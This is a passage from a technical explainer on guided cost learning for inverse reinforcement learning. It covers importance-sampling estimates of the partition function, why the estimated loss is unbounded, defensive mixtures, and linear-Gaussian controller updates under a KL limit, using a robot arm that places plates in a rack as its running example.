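in which the logarithm tames large ratios. They showed that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient if log(p/q) varies little between trajectories drawn from the model. The reason is that q produces a typical trajectory of the model about exp(KL) times less often than the model does, so it takes about that many draws to see one. Their lower bound comes from the hardest quantity to average, which turns out to be the constant function 1. Averaging p/q times 1 gives Ẑ/Z, so the hardest case is the estimation of Z itself.

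One of their examples compares two binomial distributions with 100 trials, where the samples come from the one with success probability 0.5 and the target has 0.7. Their formula based on KL gives about 3,700 samples, and the one based on variance gives about 2.8 million. The KL count is never larger than the variance count because exp(KL) ≤ 1 + χ², which *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) derives from Jensen's inequality. KL can also be finite when the variance is infinite. But the KL count is still far too large in the 700-dimensional illustration, where a q with half the right variance has a KL divergence of 107, and exp(107) is about 10⁴⁶.

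The condition on log(p/q) matters because the exp(KL) rule can fail without it. For the controller that reaches the slot in 1% of runs, KL is 2.57 and exp(KL) is 13, but there is an 88% chance that all 13 runs miss the slot. The ratio p/q is 66 at the slot and below 1 everywhere else, so no trajectory has a log(p/q) close to the average. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems: the estimate converges to the truth if and only if p/q, at a trajectory drawn from the model, becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. In the example, the number of samples should be much larger than 66.

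Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, dropped the condition and asked how many samples suffice to estimate Z within a factor of 1 ± ε, whatever the shape of the two distributions. Their answer depends on coverage, which is the probability that a trajectory drawn from the model has a ratio p/q of at least t. The average of this probability over t from 0 to M falls as M grows. If M is the value at which the average reaches ε, about M/ε samples are enough, and for some pairs of distributions no method can succeed with fewer.

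The same analysis yields bounds for each way of measuring the mismatch, known collectively as f-divergences:

| What is known about the mismatch | Samples needed in the worst case, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Only the total variation distance | No finite number may be enough |
| KL divergence | exp(constant × KL/ε) / ε |
| Chi-square divergence | χ²/ε² |
| A measure that punishes large ratios more strongly | 1/ε² once ε is small |

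The second row is much more pessimistic than exp(KL). For an accuracy of 10%, it multiplies KL by ten inside the exponential, because the KL divergence can be moderate even when there is a rare trajectory like the one at the slot. These are worst cases, and a particular controller may do much better. But someone with a robot knows neither the divergence nor the coverage, since both depend on the model's density and therefore on Z.

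Two other results in the paper are relevant to cost learning. First, drawing an approximate sample from the model takes fewer draws from q than estimating Z does, so a robot may be able to imitate the demonstrators before it can estimate how probable their behaviour is. Second, avoiding an underestimate of Z, which is the more dangerous error in cost learning, takes fewer samples than bounding Z from both sides. The estimator that achieves this uses a high quantile of the weights instead of their mean, and it may overestimate Z by a large factor.

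### A loss with no lower bound

Because the optimiser gains whenever Ẑ is too small, the estimated loss can fall without limit. To see this, suppose that no sample resembles a demonstration, so a flexible network can change the cost of one without changing the cost of the other. Lower the cost of every demonstration by k. The two terms of the estimated loss then change as follows:

(1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) falls by k, and

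log (1/M) Σ_j exp(−c_θ(τ_j))/q(τ_j) stays the same.

The loss falls by k, and k can be arbitrarily large, so the loss has no lower bound. The cost in Finn and colleagues' experiments could not be negative, but the loss is still unbounded under that constraint. Raising the cost of every sample by k while leaving the demonstrations' costs unchanged multiplies each weight by exp(−k), so the second term falls by k instead.

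If there are only finitely many possible trajectories, the exact loss has a lower bound. In a continuous space, even the exact loss can fall without limit if the cost function is flexible enough to assign ever lower costs to an ever narrower region around each demonstration. Sampling makes the problem much worse because these regions no longer have to be narrow, as long as they contain none of the samples.

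The remedy that Finn and colleagues used, adding each batch's demonstrations to its samples, restores a lower bound. To prove this, let μ(τ) be the density assigned to each trajectory in the combined set of N demonstrations and M samples. (Choosing μ is part of choosing the sampling distribution.) Every term in the sum for Z is positive, so leaving out the M samples can only make it smaller. Applying Jensen's inequality to the remaining N terms gives

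log Ẑ ≥ log (N/(N+M)) − (1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) − (1/N) Σ_i log μ(τ_i).

Adding the mean cost of the demonstrations to both sides cancels the only term that contains the cost:

L̂(θ) ≥ log (N/(N+M)) − (1/N) Σ_i log μ(τ_i).

The right-hand side does not depend on θ as long as μ stays fixed, so no change to the cost can push the loss below it. The same demonstrations must appear in both terms, so the algorithm adds the demonstrations from the current batch rather than an arbitrary selection.

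In the four-trajectory example, the estimated loss had no minimum when the only samples were at 2 and 5 cm. If we add the five demonstrations, four at the slot and one at 1 cm, and let μ be the average density of the seven trajectories, using the observed frequencies for the demonstrators, the loss has a minimum at θ = 1.84. This is within 7% of θ = 1.73, where the exact loss, computed from all four trajectories, has its minimum. Such a good result depends on knowing the demonstrators' density.

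Training can diverge in the same way in energy-based models, which give an image or a sound a probability proportional to exp(−energy), so energy plays the role of cost. In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) noticed that training often diverged when the energies of the generated samples were not comparable to those of the real data. Training an ordinary classifier did not diverge, and they suspected this was because its output is a share of a total and so always lies between 0 and 1. Adding the demonstrations to the sum for Z has a similar effect, because each demonstration's weight becomes a share of a total that includes it.

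*Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) replaces log Z with e^(−b)·Z + b − 1, where b is a learned number. This expression is never smaller than log Z and equals it when b = log Z. Because Z is now outside the logarithm, its importance-sampling estimate Ẑ gives an unbiased gradient. This works well when fresh samples are very easy to generate. If the samples are a fixed set of recorded runs, however, the best b is log Ẑ, and with that b the new loss equals the old one and still has no lower bound.

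Adding the demonstrations keeps the loss from decreasing without bound, but it gives no information about trajectories that resemble neither the demonstrations nor the samples. Their costs do not appear in L̂, so the network could assign a lower cost to throwing a plate across the room than to placing it in its slot without changing the loss. The only way to find such an error is to run the arm on trajectories that have low cost under the current cost function.

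## Choosing the distribution to sample from

The number of robot runs needed to estimate Z depends mainly on how well the sampling distribution q fits the model. Early methods fixed q before learning began, either at random behaviour or close to the demonstrations, whereas guided cost learning keeps changing q during learning.

### The ideal distribution

The variance of the weights is zero when q is the model, as in the four-trajectory example, and for no other distribution. A variance cannot be negative, so for any q

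E_q[w²] ≥ (E_q[w])² = Z²,

and the two sides are equal only if every trajectory has the same weight. The weights average Z, so that common weight must be Z. Setting exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ) equal to Z gives

q(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z.

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls a sampling distribution of this kind "perfect, but unattainable". For a robot, the difficulty is more than the unknown Z in the formula. With deterministic dynamics, producing such a trajectory one step at a time means choosing action a in state s with probability

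exp(−c_θ(s, a)) · Z(s′) / Z(s),

where s′ is the next state and Z(s) is the partition function of everything that can follow s. A program that knew these values would already have solved the control problem, and the Z we wanted would be one of them. Shkurti, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, adds that the best q changes at every gradient step, because the cost does.

The model is the best distribution to sample from when estimating Z, but not quite the best for estimating the gradient. For a self-normalised average of a quantity f with true mean I, LLorente and Martino show that the variance is lowest when q is proportional to |f − I| times the model's density. In the four-trajectory example, f is the distance from the slot. Under this rule, 50% of the runs end at the slot, 23% at 1 cm, 24% at 2 cm and 3% at 5 cm, so high-cost outcomes are sampled more often than under the model.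 With 100 runs, the typical error of the mean distance is 0.059 cm, compared with 0.072 cm for samples from the model. Because this gain is small and a neural cost has thousands of parameters, each with its own best q, the model is a reasonable target for both purposes.

### A fixed policy

Boularias and colleagues gave up on the ideal q and sampled from a fixed policy. Their method, relative entropy IRL, looks for a distribution P over trajectories that stays as close as possible to Q, the distribution that some baseline policy would produce, while roughly matching the demonstrations:

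minimise Σ_τ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/Q(τ)), subject to |Σ_τ P(τ) f_i(τ) − f̂_i| ≤ ε_i for every feature i.

Here f_i(τ) is the discounted sum of feature i along the trajectory and f̂_i is its average in the demonstrations. The tolerance ε_i comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, and shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The solution has the familiar exponential form,

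P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(Σ_i θ_i f_i(τ)) / Z(θ),

with θ_i as reward weights. To find them, the algorithm maximises

Σ_i θ_i f̂_i − ln Z(θ) − Σ_i |θ_i| ε_i.

This function is concave, and its last term penalises large weights, so the method relies less on features that the demonstrations barely support. Only the gradient of ln Z requires sampled trajectories.

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on three problems, including a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states (positions and velocities) and five actions, where acceleration worked 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The reward had three features: crossing the finish line, leaving the track, and a constant. Given ten expert demonstrations and samples from a uniformly random policy, the method learned a reward close to the expert's. A maximum-entropy method that first learned the transition probabilities did equally well, but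 it had the advantage of being given the states that could follow each action. A nearest-neighbour method that copied the expert's actions needed about 100 demonstrations to match them.

Another test problem was a 50 × 50 grid with a goal in one corner, random penalties elsewhere and moves that failed 30% of the time. Relative entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the expert's with only ten uniformly sampled trajectories. The method with learned transition probabilities missed the reward at the goal altogether because its model of the grid was inaccurate.

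The hardest problem was ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it. The researchers recorded 17 human movements, used ten as demonstrations and started the policy search from disturbed versions of the other seven. The reward had 290 features, made from 29 quantities, including whether the ball was in the cup, in each of ten time windows. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to policies that caught the ball every time in simulation.

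These successes do not mean that the samples gave a good estimate of Z. A racetrack run of 40 steps with five actions has 5⁴⁰ possible action sequences. If, for example, the model gave two actions equal probability at every step and the rest zero, estimating Z would take about 2.5⁴⁰, or 8 × 10¹⁵, uniformly random runs by the exp(KL) rule. In the racetrack and grid tests, however, the researchers evaluated each reward by its optimal policy, which they computed with the true transition probabilities. With only three features, a reward can lead to the right policy even if the estimate of Z is far off, as long as it makes finishing attractive and leaving the track unattractive.

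A neural cost for the plate task has no such protection. Random torques make the arm flail, and almost none of the samples come near the rack. A network can easily distinguish flailing from a careful human movement, so it can fit the demonstrations without learning how a gentle placement differs from a rough one.

### Samples near the demonstrations

Sampling close to the demonstrations supplies those harder comparisons. Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, did this for systems with random noise in the controls. Path integral methods compute good controls by averaging over many noisy runs, on the assumption that noisier controls are cheaper to use. Their model gives a trajectory the probability

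P(τ_m) = exp(−S(τ_m)/λ) / Σ_k exp(−S(τ_k)/λ),

where S is the cost of a path, λ is a constant, and the sum covers the demonstrations and the sampled trajectories.

The method was tested on a simulated point mass that had to move from one corner of a square to the other across a landscape of random bumps. The unknown part of the cost was a weighted sum of six features. One optimal trajectory served as the demonstration, and 50 more trajectories were generated by adding noise to the parameters of a policy that reproduced it. In each round, the algorithm fitted the weights, computed the best trajectory for the new cost and added it to the set. The cost estimate improved over the rounds, though the paper described the results as preliminary.

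Their sum does not divide by a sampling density, so the average of exp(−c) over samples from q estimates ∫ q(τ) exp(−c(τ)) dτ instead of Z. The fitted model is then proportional to q(τ) exp(−c(τ)), the same form as in relative entropy IRL with q as the baseline, and the cost captures only how the demonstrations differ from the samples. In the four-trajectory example, the correct θ is 1.73. If the samples come from the model with θ = 1 and the algorithm does not correct for their density, it learns 0.73. If they come from a controller that already behaves like the demonstrators, it learns zero. An adaptive sampler would therefore drive the learned cost toward zero as the controller improved. Finn and colleagues found in a test that dropping the importance weights led to a poor fit.

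Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues applied path integral IRL to robot arms in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013). They learned one cost for choosing among the joint positions that put the hand in the same place, and another for planning whole grasping movements. Their method required the demonstrations to be only locally optimal, and it selected useful features by penalizing the absolute size of the feature weights. According to Finn and colleagues, this method also sampled near the demonstrations and omitted the importance weights.

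In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) point out that nearby samples give no information about the rest of the space, and they replace random samples with solutions to the control problem. In each iteration, a solver computes the best trajectory for the current cost, and the algorithm adjusts the feature weights to make the demonstration more probable than that trajectory. It accepts the adjustment only if the solver's next trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost.

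One experiment compared the new method with two older path-integral methods that started from 20 noisy copies of the demonstration. Each method had to learn to steer a simulated point mass around one, four or five obstacles. The new method converged in six iterations with one obstacle and in two with four or five. One of the older methods never learned to avoid obstacles. The other learned a cost on the four-obstacle map that left the point mass stuck behind the obstacles from some starting points.

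For these maps, Mehrdad and colleagues compared the demonstration with a single trajectory at a time, which is too few to estimate Z well. The acceptance test seems to largely compensate for the poor estimate, since the algorithm failed to find a good cost when they removed the test and two other safeguards. The solver also needs a model of the dynamics, which the plate task lacks.

### Adapting the sampler to the cost

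In guided cost learning, the controller serves as q, and its training on the current cost aims to bring q close to the model p. The objective follows from the KL divergence between them:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p(τ)] = E_q[c_θ(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z.

Since log Z is the same for every q, the sampler can ignore it and minimise

J(q) = E_q[c_θ(τ)] − H(q),

where H(q) = −E_q[log q(τ)] is the entropy. The controller should have a low expected cost and be as random as possible otherwise. Both terms are averages over the robot's own runs, so they are easy to estimate. The opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), is an average over trajectories from the model, which nobody can sample.

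J(q) is also minus the average logarithm of the weights, E_q[log w]. This average equals log Z minus KL(q‖p), so it is at most log Z, because a KL divergence is never negative. In the four-trajectory example, KL(q‖p) is the shortfall of 1.03 for a single uniform sample. Training the sampler therefore also reduces the bias of log Ẑ, at least when the estimate uses one trajectory.

Cost learning breaks down without the entropy term. Suppose the sampler minimises expected cost alone and finishes training before each update to the cost. In the four-trajectory example with a positive θ, every run then ends at the slot with a weight of 1. The estimate Ẑ is always 1 instead of 1.51, and its zero variance gives no sign of the error. The samples have a mean distance of zero and the demonstrations 0.2 cm, so gradient descent lowers θ. Once θ is below zero, the lowest-cost outcome is 5 cm from the slot,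 the sampler switches to it, and gradient descent raises θ again. The procedure settles at θ = 0, where every outcome has the same cost.

Without the entropy term, a sampler that always finds the lowest-cost trajectory reduces the loss to the mean cost of the demonstrations minus the lowest cost of any trajectory. A constant cost makes this loss zero, its minimum, so it scores better than the true cost whenever the demonstrators are less than perfect. The entropy term prevents this by making the sampler produce mistakes at the rate the model predicts, so cost learning can compare them with the demonstrators' mistakes. In a one-dimensional case with cost ½ku² for an action u, the best sampling distribution q is a Gaussian with variance 1/k, so the controller's actions vary less when errors have a higher cost.

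### A different divergence from the variance

In a follow-up paper in 2016, Finn and colleagues wrote that guided cost learning optimises q to minimise the variance of the importance-sampling estimate, but they gave J(q) as the loss, which is a different objective. The variance is proportional to χ²(p‖q), while minimising J(q) minimises KL(q‖p). Both divergences reach zero when q equals the model p, so the difference would not matter if the controller could represent any distribution. Llorente and Martino warn that the results can differ greatly when q is limited to a restricted family, and the trajectory distributions in guided cost learning are all Gaussian.

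Suppose the arm can reach the slot equally well from the left and from the right, and the model gives each approach a probability of one half. A controller that always goes left, but otherwise varies as the model does, produces each left-hand trajectory twice as often as the model. Every sampled weight is then Z · p/q = Z/2. Because the weights are all equal, the effective sample size equals the number of samples, and the estimate is the same in every batch. But the estimate is half the true value, because the controller never samples the right-hand trajectories.

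Suppose that half the demonstrators go right. The gradient with respect to each approach's cost is its demonstrated share minus its sampled share, which is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the left-hand approach and 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 for the right-hand one. Gradient descent therefore raises the cost of going left and lowers the cost of going right, although the model's probabilities for both were already correct. A controller that explores only locally may never find the right-hand approach, even after its cost has fallen.

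Llorente and Martino fitted a single Gaussian q to a one-dimensional target p with two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. KL(q‖p) has two equally good minima, each covering one peak. KL(p‖q) has a single minimum at mean 0 and standard deviation 3.04, which spans both peaks. Minimizing χ² gives a Gaussian at least that wide. The table gives values calculated for the narrow and the wide Gaussian.

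| | Narrow q, on one peak | Wide q, across both |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p), the sampler's objective up to a constant | 0.69 | 5.8 |
| χ²(p‖q), which determines the variance of the weights | about 10⁶² | 2.5 |
| Typical Ẑ from 100 samples | 0.5 Z | within 16% of Z |
| Typical effective sample size out of 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Samples within two standard deviations of a peak | 95% | 32% |

The sampler's objective strongly favours the narrow distribution q, even though estimates of the partition function from its samples have an extremely large true variance. The variance measured from the samples is zero, because all of the true variance comes from trajectories that q almost never produces.

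Minimising the opposite divergence would not necessarily solve the problem, because any adaptive method can match only the samples it has. Owen used the cross-entropy method, an adaptive method for rare events, to estimate the probability that the larger of two Gaussian variables exceeds 6. The method moves q to match the moments of its weighted samples, which is how one minimises KL(p‖q) for a Gaussian q. The event can happen in two equally likely ways, but after ten rounds of 1,000 samples each, q had moved towards only one of them, and the estimate was about half the true value.

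But q is also the policy that has to do the task, which is a good reason to prefer the narrow distribution. Finn and colleagues argue that a policy too simple to represent every good behaviour should do some of them well rather than spread itself over everything in between. Two-thirds of the wide Gaussian's samples fall outside both peaks, which for the arm could mean steering the plate into the bars of the rack. A controller that always goes left puts plates away well enough, but its samples give a poor estimate of Z, and guided cost learning uses the same distribution for both purposes.

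### Mixing in the demonstrations

Adding the demonstrations to the samples, which also keeps the loss bounded, repairs much of this damage. The demonstrations have low cost because training makes it low, so they lie where exp(−c) is large, and this is where missing trajectories do the most harm. If half of the combined set comes from the demonstrators' distribution and half from q, its density is

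μ(τ) = ½ p_demo(τ) + ½ q(τ),

and the weights become exp(−c_θ(τ))/μ(τ). In the example with two approaches, a quarter of the combined set now goes right. Left-hand trajectories have a weight of ⅔Z and right-hand ones 2Z, which average to Z in the proportions three to one. With 100 trajectories, the typical error of Ẑ is 6%.

The improvement is just as large for the poor controller that reaches the slot in 1% of runs. The demonstrators end there 80% of the time and at 1 cm otherwise, so 40.5% of runs drawn from the mixture reach the slot. The weight of a run that reaches it falls from 100 to 2.5, χ² falls from 43 to 0.36, and the typical error with 50 trajectories falls from 93% to 8%.

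Statisticians call the same device a defensive mixture, which Owen credits to Hesterberg (1995). If a share α of the samples comes from the model, μ is at least α times the model's density, so no weight can exceed Z/α. The demonstrators' distribution is a good substitute for the model once the learned cost is roughly right.

Finn and colleagues approximated the unknown p_demo with a single Gaussian, which is a crude fit. A full covariance matrix for 700 torques has about 245,000 separate entries, and there were only 20 demonstrations of the plate task, so any usable estimate has to assume a simpler structure. They judged the approximation accurate enough after testing it on a point mass, but the demonstrations in that test came from Gaussian distributions, which favours the method.

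Demonstrations with two peaks would be harder to handle. A single Gaussian fitted to the two peaks in the table is the wide one, whose density at the centre of each peak is about five times too low. If q covers only the left peak, the average Ẑ is 2.4 times the true value instead of half of it. The right-hand peak receives 74% of the total weight instead of 50%, so training raises its cost unnecessarily. Overestimating Z is the safer error, but the gradient is still wrong. In their follow-up paper, Finn and colleagues suggest using the current model's density for the demonstrations, which avoids the Gaussian but requires an estimate of Z to calculate the weights.

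### Reusing runs from earlier controllers

Robot runs are time-consuming, so guided cost learning keeps the trajectories from all its past controllers. These trajectories come from different distributions, so they have to be weighted. If exp(−c) for each trajectory is divided by the density of the controller that produced it, the average still equals Z in expectation, but a single improbable run can dominate it. Suppose that an early controller reaches the slot in 1% of runs and a later one in 70%. A run in which the early controller reaches the slot gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, even though such runs have since become common.

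Finn and colleagues instead divide by the average density of all k controllers, which they call a fusion distribution:

q̄(τ) = (1/k) Σ_κ q_κ(τ).

The lucky run now has a density of (0.01 + 0.70)/2 = 0.355 and a weight of 2.8, the same as any other run that reaches the slot. If each controller contributes the same number of runs, the pooled set has density q̄, and the mean weight is ∫ q̄(τ) · exp(−c_θ(τ))/q̄(τ) dτ = Z. If the numbers differ, q̄ must average the densities in proportion to each controller's number of runs. Owen shows that these weights have lower variance than weights based on each sample's own distribution. They are known as the balance heuristic in computer graphics, where they combine different ways of tracing light.

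Using q̄ requires the program to evaluate every stored trajectory under every past controller. This needs only the action probabilities, so it takes computing time but no further runs of the robot. Including old controllers keeps q̄ broader than the current controller, which helps if they explored different approaches before training settled on one.

The proof that the mean weight is Z assumes that the controllers were fixed in advance, but each controller in guided cost learning depends on the runs of earlier ones. If an early run has a low cost, later controllers move towards it, which raises its density under q̄ and lowers its weight. Owen points out the same dependence in adaptive multiple importance sampling, a statistical method that also pools its rounds, and says it makes unbiased estimates hard to obtain. Ẑ may therefore be slightly biased when the algorithm reuses its runs, even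 though Z is the one quantity that simple importance sampling estimates without bias.

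## How guided cost learning trains a cost and a policy together

Guided cost learning has two nested loops. Each round of the outer loop runs the robot and improves its controller a little. The inner loop fits the neural cost function to the demonstrations and all the runs so far, without running the robot again.

### The outer loop

The algorithm needs a controller to begin with. In simulation, Finn and colleagues tried both a random controller that explored around the starting state and one that they fitted to the demonstrations. The fitted controller followed the average demonstration and varied most where the demonstrations differed most. On the real arm they always started with a fitted one. Each round then has four steps:

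1. Run the current controller a few times and record the trajectories.
2. Add them to the pool of trajectories from earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost, using the demonstrations and the whole pool.
4. Improve the controller under the new cost, using the latest trajectories.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the cost and the controller.

In the simulated experiments, each round had five runs. Five runs of the plate task take 25 seconds. Step 4 needs no further runs because the program can use the new network to recompute the costs of the latest five.

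The cost update can use the whole pool because importance weights correct for trajectories that came from old controllers. But improving the controller requires knowing how the arm responds to small changes in torque near its current motion, and runs that followed a very different path give little information about that.

The robot can practise on a different version of the task from the one people demonstrated. For the plate, Finn and colleagues collected demonstrations at nine positions along the rack, and the arm practised at a tenth position among them. The robot's runs can be compared with the demonstrations because the inputs to the cost are positions and velocities relative to the target. Each target has its own feasible trajectories and therefore its own Z, but the loss contains only one Z. Finn and colleagues suspect that practising on a new version improves the cost, because demonstrations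 cover only a small part of the ways a task can vary.

### The inner loop

Step 3 is itself a loop. In each iteration, the program draws a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch of trajectories from the pool, and adds the demonstrations to the second batch. It then computes the weighted gradient from the two batches and changes θ by a small step. The weights use the average density of all past controllers, with a Gaussian approximation for the demonstrations.

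Training on random batches, which is standard for neural networks, biases the gradient here. An ordinary loss is a sum with one term per example, so its gradient on a random batch is right on average. The estimate of log Z is the logarithm of a sum over the whole pool, which can't be split into one term per trajectory. Suppose the pool contains each of the four trajectories from the earlier example once, with a uniform q and θ = 1. The weighted mean distance is 0.445 cm over the whole pool but averages 0.84 cm over batches of two, so the estimated gradient averages −0.64 instead of −0.245.

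Finn and colleagues found that training worked with batches all the same, as long as the added demonstrations kept the loss bounded.

### Cost learning inside policy search

Guided cost learning updates the cost inside the search for a policy, whereas most early IRL algorithms solve a control problem inside each update to the cost. It can update the cost with thousands of gradient steps between two batches of runs, while it updates the controller with one limited step per round.

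This removes most of the physical work. Finn and colleagues used 90 runs to learn the plate task, which amounted to seven and a half minutes of motion. The nested loop in the earlier illustration would have taken nearly six days.

The importance weights allow the controller to lag behind the cost. Gleave and Toyer explain that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each cost update can be enough, although a controller that lags too far behind gives poor estimates.

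The policy produces the runs from which the algorithm estimates Z, and a fixed policy would keep producing the same kind of run in every round. Policy learning therefore has a purpose in the method, although one of the paper's reviewers for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published it, doubted that a policy was needed and wrote that policy learning "appears to be forced into the formulation".

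Another reviewer wondered whether alternating between the two updates would leave the algorithm stuck in a local optimum. Finn and colleagues do not prove that it converges, but later researchers proved convergence for other algorithms that alternate in this way. Zeng, Garcia and Li (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, showed that their algorithm reaches a stationary solution, where the gradient is zero. This may still be a local optimum. The algorithm in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) takes a single approximate policy step for each reward step and has guarantees for the reward it recovers. These results suggest that alternation is sound in principle, but they do not cover guided cost learning, which reuses runs and uses Gaussian controllers.

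### Fitting the dynamics to five runs

Levine and Abbeel published the controller update in 2014, in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*. The controller is linear-Gaussian, which means that it draws the action at step t from

π_t(a_t | s_t) = N(K_t s_t + k_t, C_t).

The matrix K_t determines how the torques respond to the state, k_t is a constant torque, and C_t is the covariance of the noise. Each time step has its own K_t, k_t and C_t. For the plate, K_t alone has 7 × 32 = 224 entries, so a controller for 100 steps has over 22,000 parameters.

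To improve the controller, the program needs to predict what a different torque would do. It approximates the dynamics at each step by a linear function with Gaussian noise:

s_{t+1} ≈ F_t s_t + G_t a_t + d_t.

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) notes that such a model can represent any continuous deterministic system that has a good linear approximation near the trajectory. The model only has to hold for one motion from one starting state, which is much easier than modelling the whole arm.

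Five runs are too few to fit even this model by ordinary regression. Each of the 32 variables in the next state has 40 unknown coefficients (for 32 current state variables, seven torques and a constant), but five runs give only five data points per time step. The arm's dynamics are much the same at neighbouring steps and in recent rounds, so Levine and Abbeel pool the transitions (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) from all steps of the current round and several earlier ones. Five runs of the plate task contribute 495 transitions.

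They fit a Gaussian mixture model to this pool. The model divides the transitions into overlapping clusters, and within each cluster the next state is a linear function of the state and action. One cluster might cover free motion and another the plate sliding along a bar. For each time step, the program estimates which clusters the five current transitions most likely belong to and uses the weighted mean and covariance of those clusters as a prior, which acts like extra data in the regression. Levine and Abbeel used five runs per round with the prior and 20 without it. *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015) also used five runs per round in all its experiments on a real robot.

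Contact makes the dynamics discontinuous, because a plate that touches a bar suddenly stops. If the plate touches the bar in two runs out of five, the regression averages the two kinds of behaviour in proportion to how often each occurred, which gives a smooth but noisier model. In a simulated task where an arm had to insert a peg into a hole, Levine and Abbeel's controllers did better than a standard method that was given the true dynamics, and they attribute this partly to the smoothing.

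### The backward pass

Once the dynamics are linear, the program approximates the cost near the current trajectory by a quadratic function. Control engineers call this combination the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, and one pass backwards through time solves it. Measure states and actions as deviations from the current trajectory, and let V′ and v′ be the second and first derivatives of the cost that remains after step t, as a function of the next state. Using subscripts for derivatives of the cost c at step t, compute

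Q_aa = c_aa + GᵀV′G, Q_as = c_as + GᵀV′F, Q_a = c_a + Gᵀv′,

Q_ss = c_ss + FᵀV′F, Q_s = c_s + Fᵀv′.

The new controller at step t is

K = −Q_aa⁻¹Q_as, k = −Q_aa⁻¹Q_a, C = Q_aa⁻¹,

and the derivatives to pass back to the previous step are

V = Q_ss − Q_asᵀQ_aa⁻¹Q_as, v = Q_s − Q_asᵀQ_aa⁻¹Q_a.

For example, let a single number s be the distance from the slot, with s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t. Each of two actions costs ½a², and the final distance costs 2s², which has a second derivative of 4. At the second action, Q_aa is 1 + 4 = 5 and Q_as is 4, so the controller corrects 80% of the remaining distance and adds noise with variance 0.2. The second derivative passed back to the first action is 4 − 16/5 = 0.8. There, Q_aa is 1.8 and Q_as is 0.8, so the controller corrects 44% of the distance and adds noise with variance 0.56. The first action can be less exact because a second correction follows.

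### When the controller can match the model

In this example, the controller's trajectories follow the maximum-entropy model exactly. The total cost c = ½a_1² + ½a_2² + 2(s_1 + a_1 + a_2)² is quadratic in the two actions, so exp(−c) is a Gaussian density up to a constant. Under that density, the distributions of a_1 and of a_2 given a_1 have the same gains and variances as the backward pass gives.

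The match is exact when the dynamics are linear and deterministic and the cost is quadratic, with enough curvature for Z to be finite. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) shows that the optimal policy in this case is the usual LQR controller plus Gaussian noise of known covariance. *max entropy lqr* (2018) proves why the noise is Gaussian. The expected quadratic cost depends only on the mean and covariance of the action, and the Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. The best covariance C then minimises ½ tr(Q_aa C) − ½ log|C|, which gives C = Q_aa⁻¹.

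The proof also allows for Gaussian noise in the dynamics. The best controller is then still linear-Gaussian, but its trajectories no longer match the model exactly because it cannot control the noise.

A plate task with contacts and a neural cost meets neither condition exactly, so the backward pass gives a Gaussian that fits the model only near the current trajectory. The importance weights have to correct for the remaining mismatch.

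### Limiting each step

The fitted dynamics are reliable only near the runs that produced them. A backward pass without any restriction could move the controller far away, to a motion for which the linear model is wrong. Levine and Abbeel therefore solve

minimise E_q[c_θ(τ)] subject to KL(q‖q̂) ≤ ε,

where q̂ is the previous controller's distribution over trajectories. The appendix of the guided cost learning paper prints "max" in this formula, which would train the controller to do the task as badly as possible. Levine and Abbeel's own paper has "min".

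The limit hardly complicates the computation. With a multiplier η for the constraint, the function to minimise is E_q[c_θ] + η(KL(q‖q̂) − ε). The KL divergence equals −H(q) − E_q[log q̂], and the dynamics cancel from it because both controllers share the same fitted model. Dividing by η and dropping the constant leaves

E_q[c_θ/η − log q̂] − H(q).

This is the sampler's objective from before, with c_θ/η − log q̂ in place of the cost. Since log q̂ is quadratic, the same backward pass solves it. The program then adjusts η and repeats the pass until the divergence is close to ε. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, report that a line search needs only three to five passes.

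When a Gaussian can match the target exactly, the new distribution is proportional to q̂ · exp(−c_θ/η). In the four-trajectory example with a uniform q̂ and ε = 0.1, η is about 3.6, and the share of runs that reach the slot rises from 25% to 39%, toward the model's 66%.

If the cost stayed fixed, repeating this update would carry the controller past 66%, until every run ended at the slot. This is because the update minimises expected cost, and the entropy in the formula above comes only from the limit on the step. Guided cost learning needs samples that match the model, so Finn and colleagues use a variant that minimises E_q[c_θ] − H(q) under the same limit. By the derivation above, the modified cost is then (c_θ − η log q̂)/(1 + η). If q̂ is already the model, this equals c_θ up to a constant, so the update leaves the controller unchanged.

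The limit also protects the controller from errors in the learned cost. After the first round, the network has been trained on only the demonstrations and a handful of runs, so its output for other motions is unreliable, and some wild motion may have a very low cost by accident. An unrestricted update would move the controller to that motion. Under a limit of 0.1, an outcome that occurs in 0.1% of runs can rise to at most about 4% in one round, however low its cost. If such runs occur, they enter the pool, and the next cost update raises their cost unless they resemble the demonstrations.

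A fixed ε would be too cautious in easy stages of a task and too bold in hard ones. Levine and colleagues adjust it by comparing the improvement that the fitted model predicted, P, with the improvement that the robot achieved, R:

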